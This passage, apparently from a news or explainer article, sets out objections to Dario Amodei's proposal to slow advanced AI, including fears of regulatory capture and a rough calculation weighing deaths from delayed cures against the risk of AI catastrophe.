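Other opponents object to slowing down at all. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, writes that Amodei's plan depends entirely on a trustworthy regulator but includes no way to get one. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. Freedom Bunker adds that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. The suspicion of large companies is reasonable, because they benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, although Diario TI reports that the proposed law would exempt smaller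 firms.

Delaying advanced AI could also mean more deaths from diseases it would have helped cure. This matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths, or about 0.07 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who takes that danger seriously will consider this a low threshold, but someone who expects a slower American pace to let a less careful developer finish first will think that delay both loses lives and increases the danger.
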